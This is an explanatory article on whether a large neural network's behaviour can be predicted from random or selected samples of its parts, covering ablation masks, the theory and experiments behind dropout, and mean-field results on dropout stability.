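# Predicting the behaviour of large neural networks from samples of their parts

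## What does it mean to predict a network from samples of its parts?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the network performs some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a passage of text. Researchers can switch off some of the units and run the rest. Any large network has far more of these partial versions than anyone could test. Researchers have studied how much a sample of them reveals about the complete network in several lines of work, from a training method of the early 2010s to attempts in 2026 to break a language model's weights into parts.

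Predicting a network from samples of its parts is of practical interest because ordinary testing has limits. A developer usually tests a model by running it on a set of inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) analyses what happens after release, when users may submit orders of magnitude more queries than were tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the diversity of uses also makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a model can fail. More realistic test inputs help only up to a point. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimates a model's behaviour from its responses to excerpts of past user traffic, and acknowledges that this method can find only the failures that occur on those excerpts.

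Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the stronger conclusion that accurate prediction in new situations is difficult, "arguably impossible", without understanding a model's internals. Many of them develop the methods that would supply this understanding, so they have some stake in the claim, and they concede that the field has so far produced few tools that make state-of-the-art systems safer in practice. Still, the basic idea is reasonable. A test set samples only a model's inputs, so sampling the model itself by switching parts off might yield information that more test inputs would not.

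### Networks and their components

The units of a network are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f. A unit with inputs y₁, y₂, … therefore computes f(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + b). Training sets the weights w and the bias b, while f is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Because f is nonlinear in the next layer, the effect of switching off several units in the same layer often differs from the sum of the effects of switching off each one alone. Networks for images commonly use convolutional filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture and respond to one local pattern.

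Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that is convenient for analysing their parts. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer consists of ordinary units and handles each token separately. Each head adds its own output to the stream, so switching a head off removes one term from the sum, but later layers take that sum as input, so their outputs change too.

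A component is any part of a network that one can switch off separately, such as a unit (neuron), a filter, an attention head or a whole layer. The investigator chooses the scale. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model with four layers of six attention heads each. The model has 24 components if one counts heads, and 12,288 if one counts the neurons in its MLP layers. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) counts 2,306 filters in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and 22,720 in the larger ResNet-50. It counts 82,944 components in a vision transformer, where each component is a row of a weight matrix.

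A mask is a list with one number per component, which is 1 if the component is kept, 0 if it is removed, and in between if it is partially removed. Applying a mask leaves a sub-network, and the full network is the sub-network whose mask contains only ones. To remove, or ablate, a component, researchers replace its value with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. The choice matters because zeros and averages can push a network into internal states that it does not normally reach (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026).

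### A classifier with four components

An invented example may help to fix these terms. Suppose that a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs by computing a score, where a positive score means cat. It has four components:

- A and B both respond to pointed ears. The next layer caps their joint contribution at 3, and either one alone is enough to reach the cap.
- C responds to whiskers and adds 1.
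- D responds to grass and subtracts 5, because most dogs in the training photographs happened to be outdoors.

The classifier also adds a bias of −2. A photograph of a cat on a sofa contains no grass, so D contributes nothing. The full network's score is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and its answer is cat.

Each component is either in or out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 masks. The mask (1, 0, 1, 1), for example, removes B. With zero as the substitute value, the 16 sub-networks produce these scores on the sofa photograph:

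| | C and D kept | only C kept | only D kept | neither C nor D kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B kept** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **only A kept** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **only B kept** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **neither A nor B kept** | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

Twelve of the 16 sub-networks answer cat, and their average score is 0.75.

### Why sampling is the only option

Every additional component doubles the number of masks, so a network with N components has 2ᴺ sub-networks. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gives this count for the dropout training method, which switches off a new random set of units each time the network processes a training example. Ten components give 1,024 sub-networks. The 24 attention heads in the model of Bushnaq and colleagues give about 17 million, still few enough to run one by one on a single input. Three hundred components give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more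 than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The 2,306 filters of ResNet-18 give a number with 695 digits.

Restricting the search to small ablations still leaves a very large number of runs. The vision transformer has about 3.4 billion pairs of components, and each pair would need its own run on every image of interest. If masks can also contain values between 0 and 1, the number of possible masks is infinite.

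Sampling is worthwhile despite these numbers because of a standard result in statistics. If one draws k masks independently at random, runs the k sub-networks on an input and averages their outputs, the standard error of the average is σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the output across masks. The formula does not include the number of possible masks, so for a given σ, a thousand random masks estimate the average equally well in a network of 300 components and in one of 80,000.

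The formula only concerns averages, though, so it can't rule out a few masks with very different outputs, which a sample will almost always miss. The average over sub-networks can also differ from the full network's output, as in the cat example, where the average is 0.75 and the full score is 2.

The full network is a very unusual mask. If each of 300 components has an even chance of being kept, about 95 per cent of sampled masks keep between 133 and 167 of them, and the probability of keeping all 300 is 1 in 2³⁰⁰. Predicting the full network from sampled sub-networks is therefore a kind of extrapolation, and it needs a justification beyond the size of the sample.

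### Three targets of prediction

"Predicting the network" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

The easiest target is the full network's output on an input that the sub-networks have also been run on. In the cat example, a majority vote of the sub-networks gives the right answer, and so does the sign of their average, even though the average is less than half the true score. One run of the full network also gives this output, so nobody needs a sample to learn it, but the comparison checks whether the sub-networks resemble the whole. If they do not, there is little point in using them to predict anything harder.

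One may instead want to predict the output after an ablation that nobody has tried yet. Shah and colleagues write f(z, C′) for a model's output on an example z after ablating a set of components C′, and they look for a simple function that estimates f(z, C′) without running the ablated model. Adding up the effects of single ablations can give the wrong estimate. In the four-component classifier, removing A alone or B alone leaves the score at 2, so adding these effects suggests that removing both is harmless too, but the score falls to −1 and the answer changes to dog. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel each other, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not.

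Another prediction target, which matters for testing, is the full network's output on new inputs. These may be in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data, or out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from it systematically. If the classifier receives a photograph of a cat on a lawn, D becomes active, the score is 3 + 1 − 2 − 5 = −3, and the network outputs "dog".

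Experiments on the sofa photograph could not have revealed this, because removing D never changes the score in the table. Even someone who had run all 16 masks, and so had no sampling error, would know only how ablations affect that photograph, not what D does on others. Running the sub-networks on the lawn photograph would help, since ten of the 16 output "dog", but then the input would no longer be new. The approach of Shah and colleagues has the same limitation, because it fits a separate set of component scores to each example, and even accurate scores for one image do not predict the network's behaviour on the next.

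Predicting the lawn case in advance requires knowing what D responds to, not just how much it contributes on a given picture. Learning this requires inputs on which D is active, or some way of reading its function from its weights.

### Sampled, selected and learned parts

The masks described so far are random. Srivastava and colleagues keep each unit independently with a fixed probability, called the keep probability, and call the resulting sub-networks thinned networks. Shah and colleagues instead remove a random subset of fixed size, 10 per cent of the components in ResNet-18 and 5 per cent in their larger models. In both cases the investigator knows the distribution of the masks, and the formula for the standard error applies. However, the sample represents only that distribution. Sub-networks that lack a tenth of their filters may behave quite differently from those that lack half.

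Other researchers optimise a mask until the remaining components perform a task as well as the full model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach, mask learning, from methods that perturb components directly and from methods that fit a linear formula to the effects of ablations. A circuit is a sub-network selected because it reproduces the full model's behaviour on one task. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how closely its behaviour matches the full model's.

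If 12 of 16 random sub-networks agree with the whole network, that tells us something about sub-networks in general. But a search through an astronomical number of masks selects for agreement on the inputs it uses, so a match on those inputs is weaker evidence that the sub-network will agree on others. In the cat example, the sub-network that keeps only A and C matches the full network's score on the sofa photograph exactly, but on the lawn photograph it still gives 2, while the full network gives −3. A circuit therefore needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to select it.

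Both sampling and selection take the list of components as given, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural parts of a network. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations appear to spread over more than one layer. If a single neuron has two unrelated functions, a mask can only remove both at once.

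A more recent response is to learn how to divide the network into parts. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices in the layers of their language model into 38,912 parameter subcomponents. Each is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers. The subcomponents and a small remainder add up to the original weights. Training shapes the subcomponents so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input, and any combination of the rest can be removed.

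Even after the parts have been learned, researchers still have to sample masks, because there are far too many to check. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the technique, draws each mask value at random between a part's estimated importance on the current input and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays whole, while a part with importance 0 can be anywhere from absent to fully present. Bushnaq and colleagues add masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. Their decomposition holds up considerably better under the random masks than under the optimised ones, and it fails completely when the optimiser is given enough steps.

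## Is a network trained with dropout the average of its thinned networks?

Dropout is the earliest of the sampling methods introduced above. The literature on it contains the strongest claim about how a network relates to its parts, which is that the full network's output is approximately the average of its thinned networks' outputs. If this held for neural networks in general, we could predict the full network's output on any input from a modest sample of thinned networks.

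In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed dropout as a remedy for overfitting. A network overfits when it fits accidental features of its training examples and therefore does worse on new ones. They blamed co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with several other specific units. Such combinations can fit the training data well but still fail on test data. Dropout breaks them up by randomly removing units.

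### The algorithm

In the basic version, each step of training goes as follows.

1. For each example in a small batch, draw a new random mask for the hidden units (those between the input and the output), with keep probability p.
2. Run the example through the resulting thinned network. A unit in the next layer now computes f(w₁r₁y₁ + w₂r₂y₂ + … + b), where each r is the mask entry of the unit that supplies y.
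3. Compare the output with the correct answer and calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. For this example, the result is zero for every weight attached to a removed unit.
4. Average these results over the batch, adjust the weights, and discard the masks.

All the thinned networks share one set of weights, so adjusting a weight for one of them also changes every other that contains the same connection. Hinton and colleagues kept each hidden unit with probability 0.5. Srivastava and colleagues found this value close to optimal for a wide range of networks, though input values usually needed a higher probability, such as 0.8.

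After training, the network runs without masks. A hidden unit that was present half the time is now always present, so the next layer would receive about twice the input it received on average in training. To correct for this, the weight scaling rule multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by p, which is the same as applying a mask in which every entry equals p. This mask is at the centre of the distribution of training masks rather than at its extreme edge, which removes part of the extrapolation problem described in the previous section. An equivalent version divides the outputs of the kept units by p during training and leaves the weights unchanged afterwards.

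Dropout worked well on the benchmarks of the time. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a standard network without extra techniques was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues cut this to about 130 by dropping half of the hidden units and limiting the size of the weights, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels.

### An ensemble of mostly untrained networks

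Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks usually reduces errors, but training them takes a lot of computation. One standard method, bagging, trains each model on a different random sample of the training examples and counts their predictions equally in the average. Hinton and colleagues described dropout as an extreme form of bagging in which each model trains on a single example and shares its weights with all the others.

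One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 800 units, so there are 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible masks for the hidden units alone, a number with 482 digits. Training for 3,000 passes through 60,000 images draws only 180 million masks. Almost none of the thinned networks is ever trained directly, so whatever ability they have comes from updates to other thinned networks that share their weights.

According to the ensemble reading of dropout, the weight-scaled network gives nearly the same answer as the average of the thinned networks, and this averaging is why dropout reduces errors. Predicting a network from a sample depends mainly on the first claim, but the second matters too, because the cause of the reduction determines which other networks we can expect to behave in the same way.

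### When the equality is exact

The output claim is exactly true for a network whose masks affect only the inputs to its final layer, if "average" means a particular kind of geometric mean. A classifier with two classes, for example, adds up contributions to a raw score s, called a logit, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The odds, meaning the probability of one class divided by that of the other, are then eˢ.

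Suppose that all masks are equally likely. Let G be the geometric mean of the first class's probability over all masks (for K masks, the K-th root of the product), and let G′ be the same for the second class. Dividing G by G′ gives the geometric mean of the odds. Because multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, this equals e raised to the average logit. G and G′ generally add up to less than 1, so one normalises by dividing each by their sum:

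G/(G + G′) = σ(average logit)

The logit is the bias plus a sum of contributions, each multiplied by a mask entry that equals 1 with probability p. Its average over the masks is therefore the bias plus p times the sum of the contributions, which is the logit the weight-scaled network computes. When p is not 0.5, the same argument works if the average weights each mask by its probability. With more than two classes, the softmax function makes each class's probability proportional to e raised to that class's logit, and the logits average in the same way.

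For example, suppose there are two units, one contributing 2 to the logit and the other −1, with no bias and a keep probability of 0.5.

| Units kept | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| first only | 2 | 0.881 |
| second only | −1 | 0.269 |
| both | 1 | 0.731 |

Weight scaling gives a logit of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622. The geometric means of the four networks' probabilities are 0.542 for the first class and 0.329 for the second, and normalizing them gives the same probability for the first class, 0.542/(0.542 + 0.329) = 0.622. The arithmetic mean of the four probabilities for the first class is 0.595, and the network with both units at full strength gives 0.731.

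The normalisation divides by a number no greater than 1, so it can't reduce a probability. Measured by the log probability of the correct answer, the scaled network therefore always does at least as well as the thinned networks do on average. In the example, normalising raises the value for one class from 0.542 to 0.622 and for the other from 0.329 to 0.378.

Baldi and Sadowski, in *Understanding Dropout* (2013), proved the sigmoid case for arbitrary keep probabilities. They also report that the equality holds only for constants and logistic functions, which include the sigmoid. The hidden layers of most networks use other functions.

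### What depth does to the average

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces a negative input with zero. Suppose a ReLU receives contributions of 1 and −1 from two units, each with a keep probability of 0.5. Over the four possible masks, its total input is 0, 1, −1 and 0, so its output is 0, 1, 0 and 0, which averages 0.25. With weight scaling, its input is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its output is 0.

The error then passes to later layers. If this ReLU feeds the final logit with a weight of 4 and is never dropped, the average logit over the masks is 1 and the normalised geometric mean is 0.731, but the scaled network gives 0.5. With contributions of 3 and 1 there would be no error, because the total input is never negative and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Errors arise only at units whose input is positive under some masks and negative under others.

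Baldi and Sadowski traced how such errors build up in a deep network of sigmoid units. The average input to a unit is exactly the sum of the average outputs below it, each multiplied by its weight and keep probability, because the masks are independent of one another. Applying the sigmoid to this average input gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of the unit's output. All of the error arises because weight scaling passes this geometric mean to the next layer in place of the arithmetic mean.

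The size of the error depends on how much the thinned networks disagree. If E is the average output of a unit and V its variance across masks, Baldi and Sadowski estimate the error as V(1 − 2E)/(1 − 2V), which is zero when all thinned networks agree. Their description of the error as always small is somewhat overstated, because their general upper limit on the estimate reaches about 0.19 when E is near 0.21 or 0.79, and in the two-unit example the formula gives an error of 0.012 where the true gap is 0.027. Their simulation gives the claim better support. They ran 10,000 random masks on fixed inputs through an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units. The gap between the true average and the scaled network's activity grew very slowly from layer to layer, and only for active units.

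Dropout training partly explains this, because it keeps the disagreement small. The variance of a unit's input is the sum of p(1 − p)w²y² over the units that feed it, so it falls when weights are small and when most units are inactive, both of which dropout favours. A network trained another way may have much larger variances, in which case there is less reason to expect the approximation to hold.

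### Running every mask

Simulations with random masks have some sampling error. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, avoided this by using networks small enough to run every thinned version. Each network had two hidden layers of ten ReLUs, which gives 2²⁰ masks, or about a million. They used seven two-class tasks: four pairs of handwritten digits, two pairs of forest types, and an artificial problem of deciding whether a point in a square lies inside a diamond. For each task they trained 50 networks with different randomly chosen training settings and ran every mask on every test example.

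The weight-scaled networks made errors at nearly the same rate as the exact geometric means, with no statistically significant difference on any of the seven tasks. Replacing the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean also changed little. The two error rates never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points, and outside the artificial task the relative difference was rarely more than 20 per cent.

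This is good evidence for the output claim, but error rate is a coarse measure. It depends only on whether each probability falls on the correct side of 0.5, so 0.622 and 0.595 count as the same answer, and two methods can have equal error rates while failing on different examples. The researchers also used the weight-scaled network's errors to decide when to stop training, which may have favoured networks for which scaling works well. The networks were very small, with only twenty hidden units.

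Larger networks have too many thinned networks to average them all, so the average has to be estimated from a sample. Srivastava and colleagues averaged the predictions of k thinned networks on MNIST for increasing values of k. The average matched the accuracy of the weight-scaled network at about k = 50 and was slightly better beyond that, though the difference was within one standard deviation. A sample this small can be enough if the thinned networks mostly agree, because the standard error of their average is then small.

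### Averaging or regularisation?

Even if the network's outputs match the average of its thinned networks' outputs, averaging may not be why dropout works. The main rival explanation is that dropout adds noise that regularises the network, meaning that it discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, place dropout among the methods that deliberately corrupt training data to stabilise predictions, and note that such corruption is known to be connected to regularisation.

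Linear regression shows the connection most clearly. Suppose that a model predicts a number t by adding up weighted inputs wᵢxᵢ, and that dropout keeps each input with probability p. Averaged over the masks, the squared error is

(t − p Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The first term is the squared error of the weight-scaled model. The second is the variance of the predictions across masks, which penalizes large weights. For instance, with contributions of 2 and −1 and p = 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 × (4 + 1) = 1.25. Srivastava and colleagues identify the whole expression as a form of ridge regression with a heavier penalty on the weights of inputs that vary more. Baldi and Sadowski obtain an approximate version for a single sigmoid unit.

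In this simple case, the ensemble and noise interpretations describe the same equation, so only experiments on nonlinear networks can distinguish between them. Several such experiments have been done.

Srivastava and colleagues replaced dropout's zeros and ones with random numbers from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the rescaled masks. This in effect never removes a unit completely, so there are no thinned networks in the original sense. It worked at least as well as ordinary dropout, with error rates of 0.95 against 1.08 per cent on MNIST and 12.5 against 12.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Calling the noisy versions an ensemble too would extend the term to almost any training with noise.

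Warde-Farley and colleagues built an ensemble that fits the literal description of bagging. They trained 360 separate networks on MNIST, each with one fixed random mask and its own weights, and combined their predictions. The ensemble's error rate was 1.66 per cent, compared with 1.06 per cent for a single dropout network with the same settings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they had chosen the settings to suit dropout and 360 is far fewer than the number of thinned networks. Still, it suggests that much of dropout's benefit comes from sharing weights. Ordinary averaging also helps after dropout. Srivastava and colleagues list a dropout network whose five best guesses missed the correct label for 18.2 per cent of photographs in the ImageNet dataset, and averaging five such networks reduced this to 16.4 per cent.

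An experiment by Warde-Farley and colleagues seems to favour the ensemble reading. They tested a variant called dropout boosting, which draws the same masks as dropout but adjusts each thinned network's weights to improve the whole ensemble's prediction rather than that network's own. If noise were all that mattered, the variant should have worked about as well as dropout. But over 50 matched settings it did no better, on average, than training without dropout.

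Noise alone is therefore not enough, but this does not rule out the penalty account. In the linear example, training on the ensemble's error would keep the first term of the equation and remove the second, so the penalty and its benefit would disappear. Both accounts therefore predict that dropout boosting will fail.

The way dropout's benefit varies with the amount of training data fits the regularisation account well. When Srivastava and colleagues varied the size of the MNIST training set, dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 examples. As the set became larger, the improvement grew, then shrank as overfitting stopped being a problem. On a collection of more than 200,000 news articles, dropout reduced the error rate only from 31.05 to 29.62 per cent.

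Warde-Farley and colleagues regard dropout as an effective ensemble method, but leave open how much of its benefit comes from averaging and how much from units learning to work in many contexts. The simplest explanation is probably that dropout penalises disagreement among thinned networks, which both limits overfitting and brings the scaled network close to their average. If so, the scaled network resembles the average because of how it was trained, and we should not expect the same of networks trained differently.

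### A recent attempt at a general theory

In *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, Dhayalkar (2025) treats each mask as a corner of a many-dimensional cube and dropout training as a random walk between corners. The paper's first theorem states that the trained network approximates the average of the thinned networks drawn during training. The derivation does not bound the error, and Dhayalkar notes that the approximation holds especially well when the model is "linear or shallow". The theorem therefore adds little to what is known about deep nonlinear networks, for which the question is open.

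The experimental test has the same restriction, because Dhayalkar first removed the ReLUs from the networks. He then compared the full network with the average of 1,000 thinned networks at a keep probability of 0.8. The two chose the same class for between 94.8 and nearly 100 per cent of the test images. But in a linear network without biases, randomly removing weights shrinks every class's average score by the same factor. This can't change the top class, so one would expect near-perfect agreement.

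The probabilities agreed much less well. Dhayalkar measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and obtained 0.53, 2.55 and 1.96 for his three networks. The divergence between complete certainty and a uniform guess among ten classes is only 2.30 in the usual units, yet he calls his values low. The gap probably arose because he left the full network's weights unscaled, although his first lemma shows that the average of a linear model's thinned versions equals the scaled model.

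From later theorems, Dhayalkar concludes that a large share of all sub-networks are "generalising". He counts a sub-network as generalising if its loss (a measure of error) on test data exceeds its loss on training data by less than 0.02. A sub-network that guesses at random on both meets this condition. The sub-networks of his largest model, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, had an average test loss of 3.11, worse than the 2.30 of uniform guessing. Even if generalising sub-networks are abundant, their abundance is little evidence of whether they resemble the full network. Dhayalkar acknowledges that large-scale and highly nonlinear settings remain to be explored.

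### Language models trained without dropout

Large language models are highly nonlinear, and most of them have probably never gone through dropout in pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) states that developers do not use it for large models. Earlier language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 dropped 10 per cent of units, while the developers of newer open models such as LLaMA do not report any dropout. They may have used it without reporting it, and this evidence ends in 2025, but there is a good reason to leave dropout out. Pretraining typically passes through the data only once (a single epoch), which leaves little opportunity for overfitting.

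Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps under these conditions. They pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which continue a text. They compared no dropout with rates of up to 30 per cent, and with "early dropout" that stops after 35 per cent of training. The models without dropout predicted held-out text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering, and marginally higher on a test of logical inference between sentences. In the largest model, performance worsened as the dropout rate rose. That model is far smaller than leading models, but the result agrees with the declining gains that Srivastava and colleagues saw with more data.

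Liu and colleagues still used dropout for later fine-tuning, which passed through small datasets two or three times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggests a dropout rate of zero for the first pass through the data and a higher rate with each repetition, so dropout could return to pretraining if developers run short of new text and have to repeat old text.

Most of the support for the ensemble reading does not apply to a model pretrained without dropout. Baldi and Sadowski point out in a longer paper that one can ask what kind of averaging "halving all the weights" performs for any set of weights, however they were obtained. The algebra of the exact case does not depend on training. But it relates the average of the thinned networks to a model with every component at strength p, whereas the language model in use has every component at full strength. In the two-unit example, the model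 at strength p gives 0.622 and the full-strength model gives 0.731.

Dividing the output of every kept component by p corrects the mean. The four logits in the example then become 0, 4, −2 and 2, and their average is 1, the same as in the full network, but their variance rises from 1.25 to 5. In a deep model, this spread would cause errors at every nonlinear step, and pretraining without dropout does not penalize it.

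There is also some indirect evidence that dropout changes how a model stores information. Liu and colleagues found that MEND, a technique for editing facts, succeeded more often on BERT models trained without dropout, though a second technique showed no difference. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact. If so, a random mask is more likely to delete a fact's only copy in a model trained without dropout. Researchers therefore have to measure, for each language model, ablation method and keep probability, whether randomly ablated copies resemble the full model.

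## When does a random fraction of a network reproduce the whole?

Dropout training brings a network close to its thinned networks by penalising their disagreement. A network may also behave much the same after units are removed at random simply because it has very many units and no single one matters much. If so, a single random sub-network can stand in for the whole, without averaging over many masks. Statistics gives an exact condition for this in the simplest case, and some theory explains when training satisfies it.

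### Sampling units from one layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units whose output is the mean of the units' contributions, (c₁ + c₂ + …)/N. On a given input, each c is a unit's activity multiplied by its outgoing weight. Now keep M units at random and divide their sum by M instead of N, a rescaling that does the job of the weight scaling rule in reverse. Averaged over all possible choices of M units, the result equals the full output. Its variance is

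(S²/M) × (1 − M/N)

where S² is the variance of the contributions across the N units. The second factor is there because no unit can enter the sample twice, so the error falls to zero when M reaches N.

With N = 10,000 and S = 1, the standard error is about 0.1 for a sample of 100 units and 0.01 for a sample of 5,000, so one per cent of the units is enough for a rough estimate. Making the network larger hardly changes the standard error of a 100-unit sample, since N appears only in the second factor.

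But suppose that one unit contributes 10,000 and the rest contribute nothing. The true output is 1. A sample of 2,500 units includes the important unit a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then 10,000/2,500 = 4. Otherwise it is 0. The estimate is correct on average but never close to 1 in any single sample. S is now 100, so the formula gives a large standard error of 1.7. But in three samples out of four, every observed contribution is zero, and an investigator who estimated S from the sample would conclude that there was no error. Reducing the true standard error to 0.1 would require keeping 9,901 of the 10,000 units.

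Whether a random fraction of a network reproduces the whole depends on how evenly training has spread the computation across the network's parts.

### Why training can make units interchangeable

In *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020) prove that in some wide networks, computation is spread evenly across the units. They call a network dropout stable if removing a set of units and rescaling the others changes its loss only slightly. They train their networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights slightly after each training example.

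The reasoning is simplest for a network with one hidden layer (called "two-layer" because it has two layers of weights). For each training example, SGD changes a unit's weights in proportion to the correct answer minus the network's output, multiplied by the effect of those weights on the unit's own contribution to the output. Other units influence this change only through the output, which is the average of all N units' contributions. When N is very large and the steps are very small, that average follows almost the same course in every training run, whatever random weights the units started with. Each unit's weights then depend on their own starting values and on this common course, but hardly at all on any other particular unit. Units that begin as independent random draws therefore stay approximately independent, and at each moment they all come from the same distribution. Physicists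 call this approximation, which replaces many separate interactions with their average, a mean-field description.

The trained network is a random sample of N units, and a sub-network is a smaller sample from the same source. Both have a loss close to that of an infinitely wide network, so their losses are close to each other. The gap depends mainly on the size of the sub-network.

For two-layer networks, the change in loss is at most of order √(log M/M), plus a term that vanishes as the training steps get smaller. The square root is 0.21 for M = 100 and 0.03 for M = 10,000. The bound also contains a constant factor that grows exponentially with the cube of the training time (the number of steps multiplied by their size). Shevchenko and Mondelli note that all existing mean-field analyses depend exponentially on this time, but that fairly short times suffice in practice. Still, the theorem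 is more useful for showing how fast the change in loss shrinks as M grows than for calculating its size in a particular network.

For deeper networks the bound is of order √((d + log M)/M), where M is now the smallest number of units kept in any layer and d is the dimension of the input. The bound is therefore small only if the sub-network keeps many more than d units in every layer.

### Conditions on the mask and the network

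The mask has to be independent of the trained weights. Any mask fixed in advance will do, even one that removes the second half of every layer. The theorem does not cover masks chosen after looking at the weights, because such a mask could remove exactly the units the network relies on most.

It also matters that the output is the mean of the units' contributions, whereas much theoretical work divides their sum by √N. Removing half of the units from such a network and rescaling the rest gives a standard error of S, whatever the width N. When the positive and negative contributions roughly balance, this error is about as large as the output. Shevchenko and Mondelli scale the updates so that the weights move substantially during training, which they distinguish from "lazy training", where the weights hardly change.

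The remaining conditions mostly keep the units similar. The starting weights are independent, the outgoing ones are bounded, and SGD uses each example only once. The main two-layer theorem also requires the function f to be smooth and bounded, like the sigmoid. An extension allows f to be unbounded under further conditions but still requires it to be smooth, which rules out the ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. Within a fixed training time, these assumptions prevent any unit from becoming dominant like the one in the example above.

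In the deep case, the first and last layers keep their random starting weights throughout training. Shevchenko and Mondelli impose this restriction for technical reasons and believe a better analysis could remove it.

*Mean-field analysis for heavy ball methods* (Wu, Kungurtsev and Mondelli, 2023) extends the result to training with momentum, where each update also includes a fraction of the previous one. It covers networks with two and three layers, and the widths do not need to grow with the input dimension. This brings the theory closer to practice, but it does not cover Adam, the method developers typically use to train language models, which combines momentum with a step size adapted to each weight.

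Wu and colleagues also describe a limitation of the deep theory. Shevchenko and Mondelli build on an analysis of deep networks whose starting weights are all independent. In that analysis, as the networks become very wide, the units within most of the middle layers end up computing the same function, so a random sample of them is as good as the full set. If the units within real networks' middle layers differ from one another, the deep theorem probably reveals little about those networks.

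### Removing half of the units in practice

Shevchenko and Mondelli also tested networks that violate several of their assumptions. They used ReLUs, trained every layer and went through the data repeatedly. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the inputs were 8,192 numbers that an existing image network had extracted from each picture. In each of 20 independent trials, they removed the second half of the units in every hidden layer after training and rescaled the rest.

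With 3,200 units per layer, the error rate rose from under 2 to about 3 per cent on MNIST and from under 14 to under 16 per cent on CIFAR-10. With 12,800 units, it rose by 0.35 percentage points for a two-layer network on MNIST, 1 point for a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points for a four-layer one.

These losses are small for removing half of a network, and they shrink with width at roughly the predicted rate. In the four-layer case they are also much smaller than the theory guarantees. With 6,400 units left per layer and 8,192 input numbers, √(d/M) is above 1, which is a very weak bound on a change in loss. But the experiments always removed half of the units, so M and N grew together. The results therefore do not test the more surprising part of the claim, that a fixed number of units is enough however large the network becomes. The loss in accuracy also increased with depth,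 although the deepest network had only four layers.

### Average loss is not behaviour

Dropout stability concerns the average loss over the training distribution, which is as coarse a measure as the error rates in the dropout experiments. Two classifiers with error rates of 2 and 3 per cent could disagree on anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent of the images. If one example in 10,000 involves an unusual situation, a sub-network could add 1 to the loss on every such example and raise the average by only 0.0001. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about rare behaviour, for which the number of samples is also a problem.

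The theorem does not cover other input distributions either. In a two-layer network, the argument about independent draws could plausibly extend to any single input chosen in advance, because the units are independent draws whatever the input. But the error still depends on S, the spread of the units' contributions on that input. An unfamiliar input may strongly activate a few units that were nearly inactive on the training data, in which case a previously adequate sample would be too small.

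### Residual networks as many short paths

Most large networks, including transformers, are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed that such networks might tolerate the loss of whole blocks because they behave like ensembles of relatively shallow networks.

With two blocks F₁ and F₂, the output for an input x is

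x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

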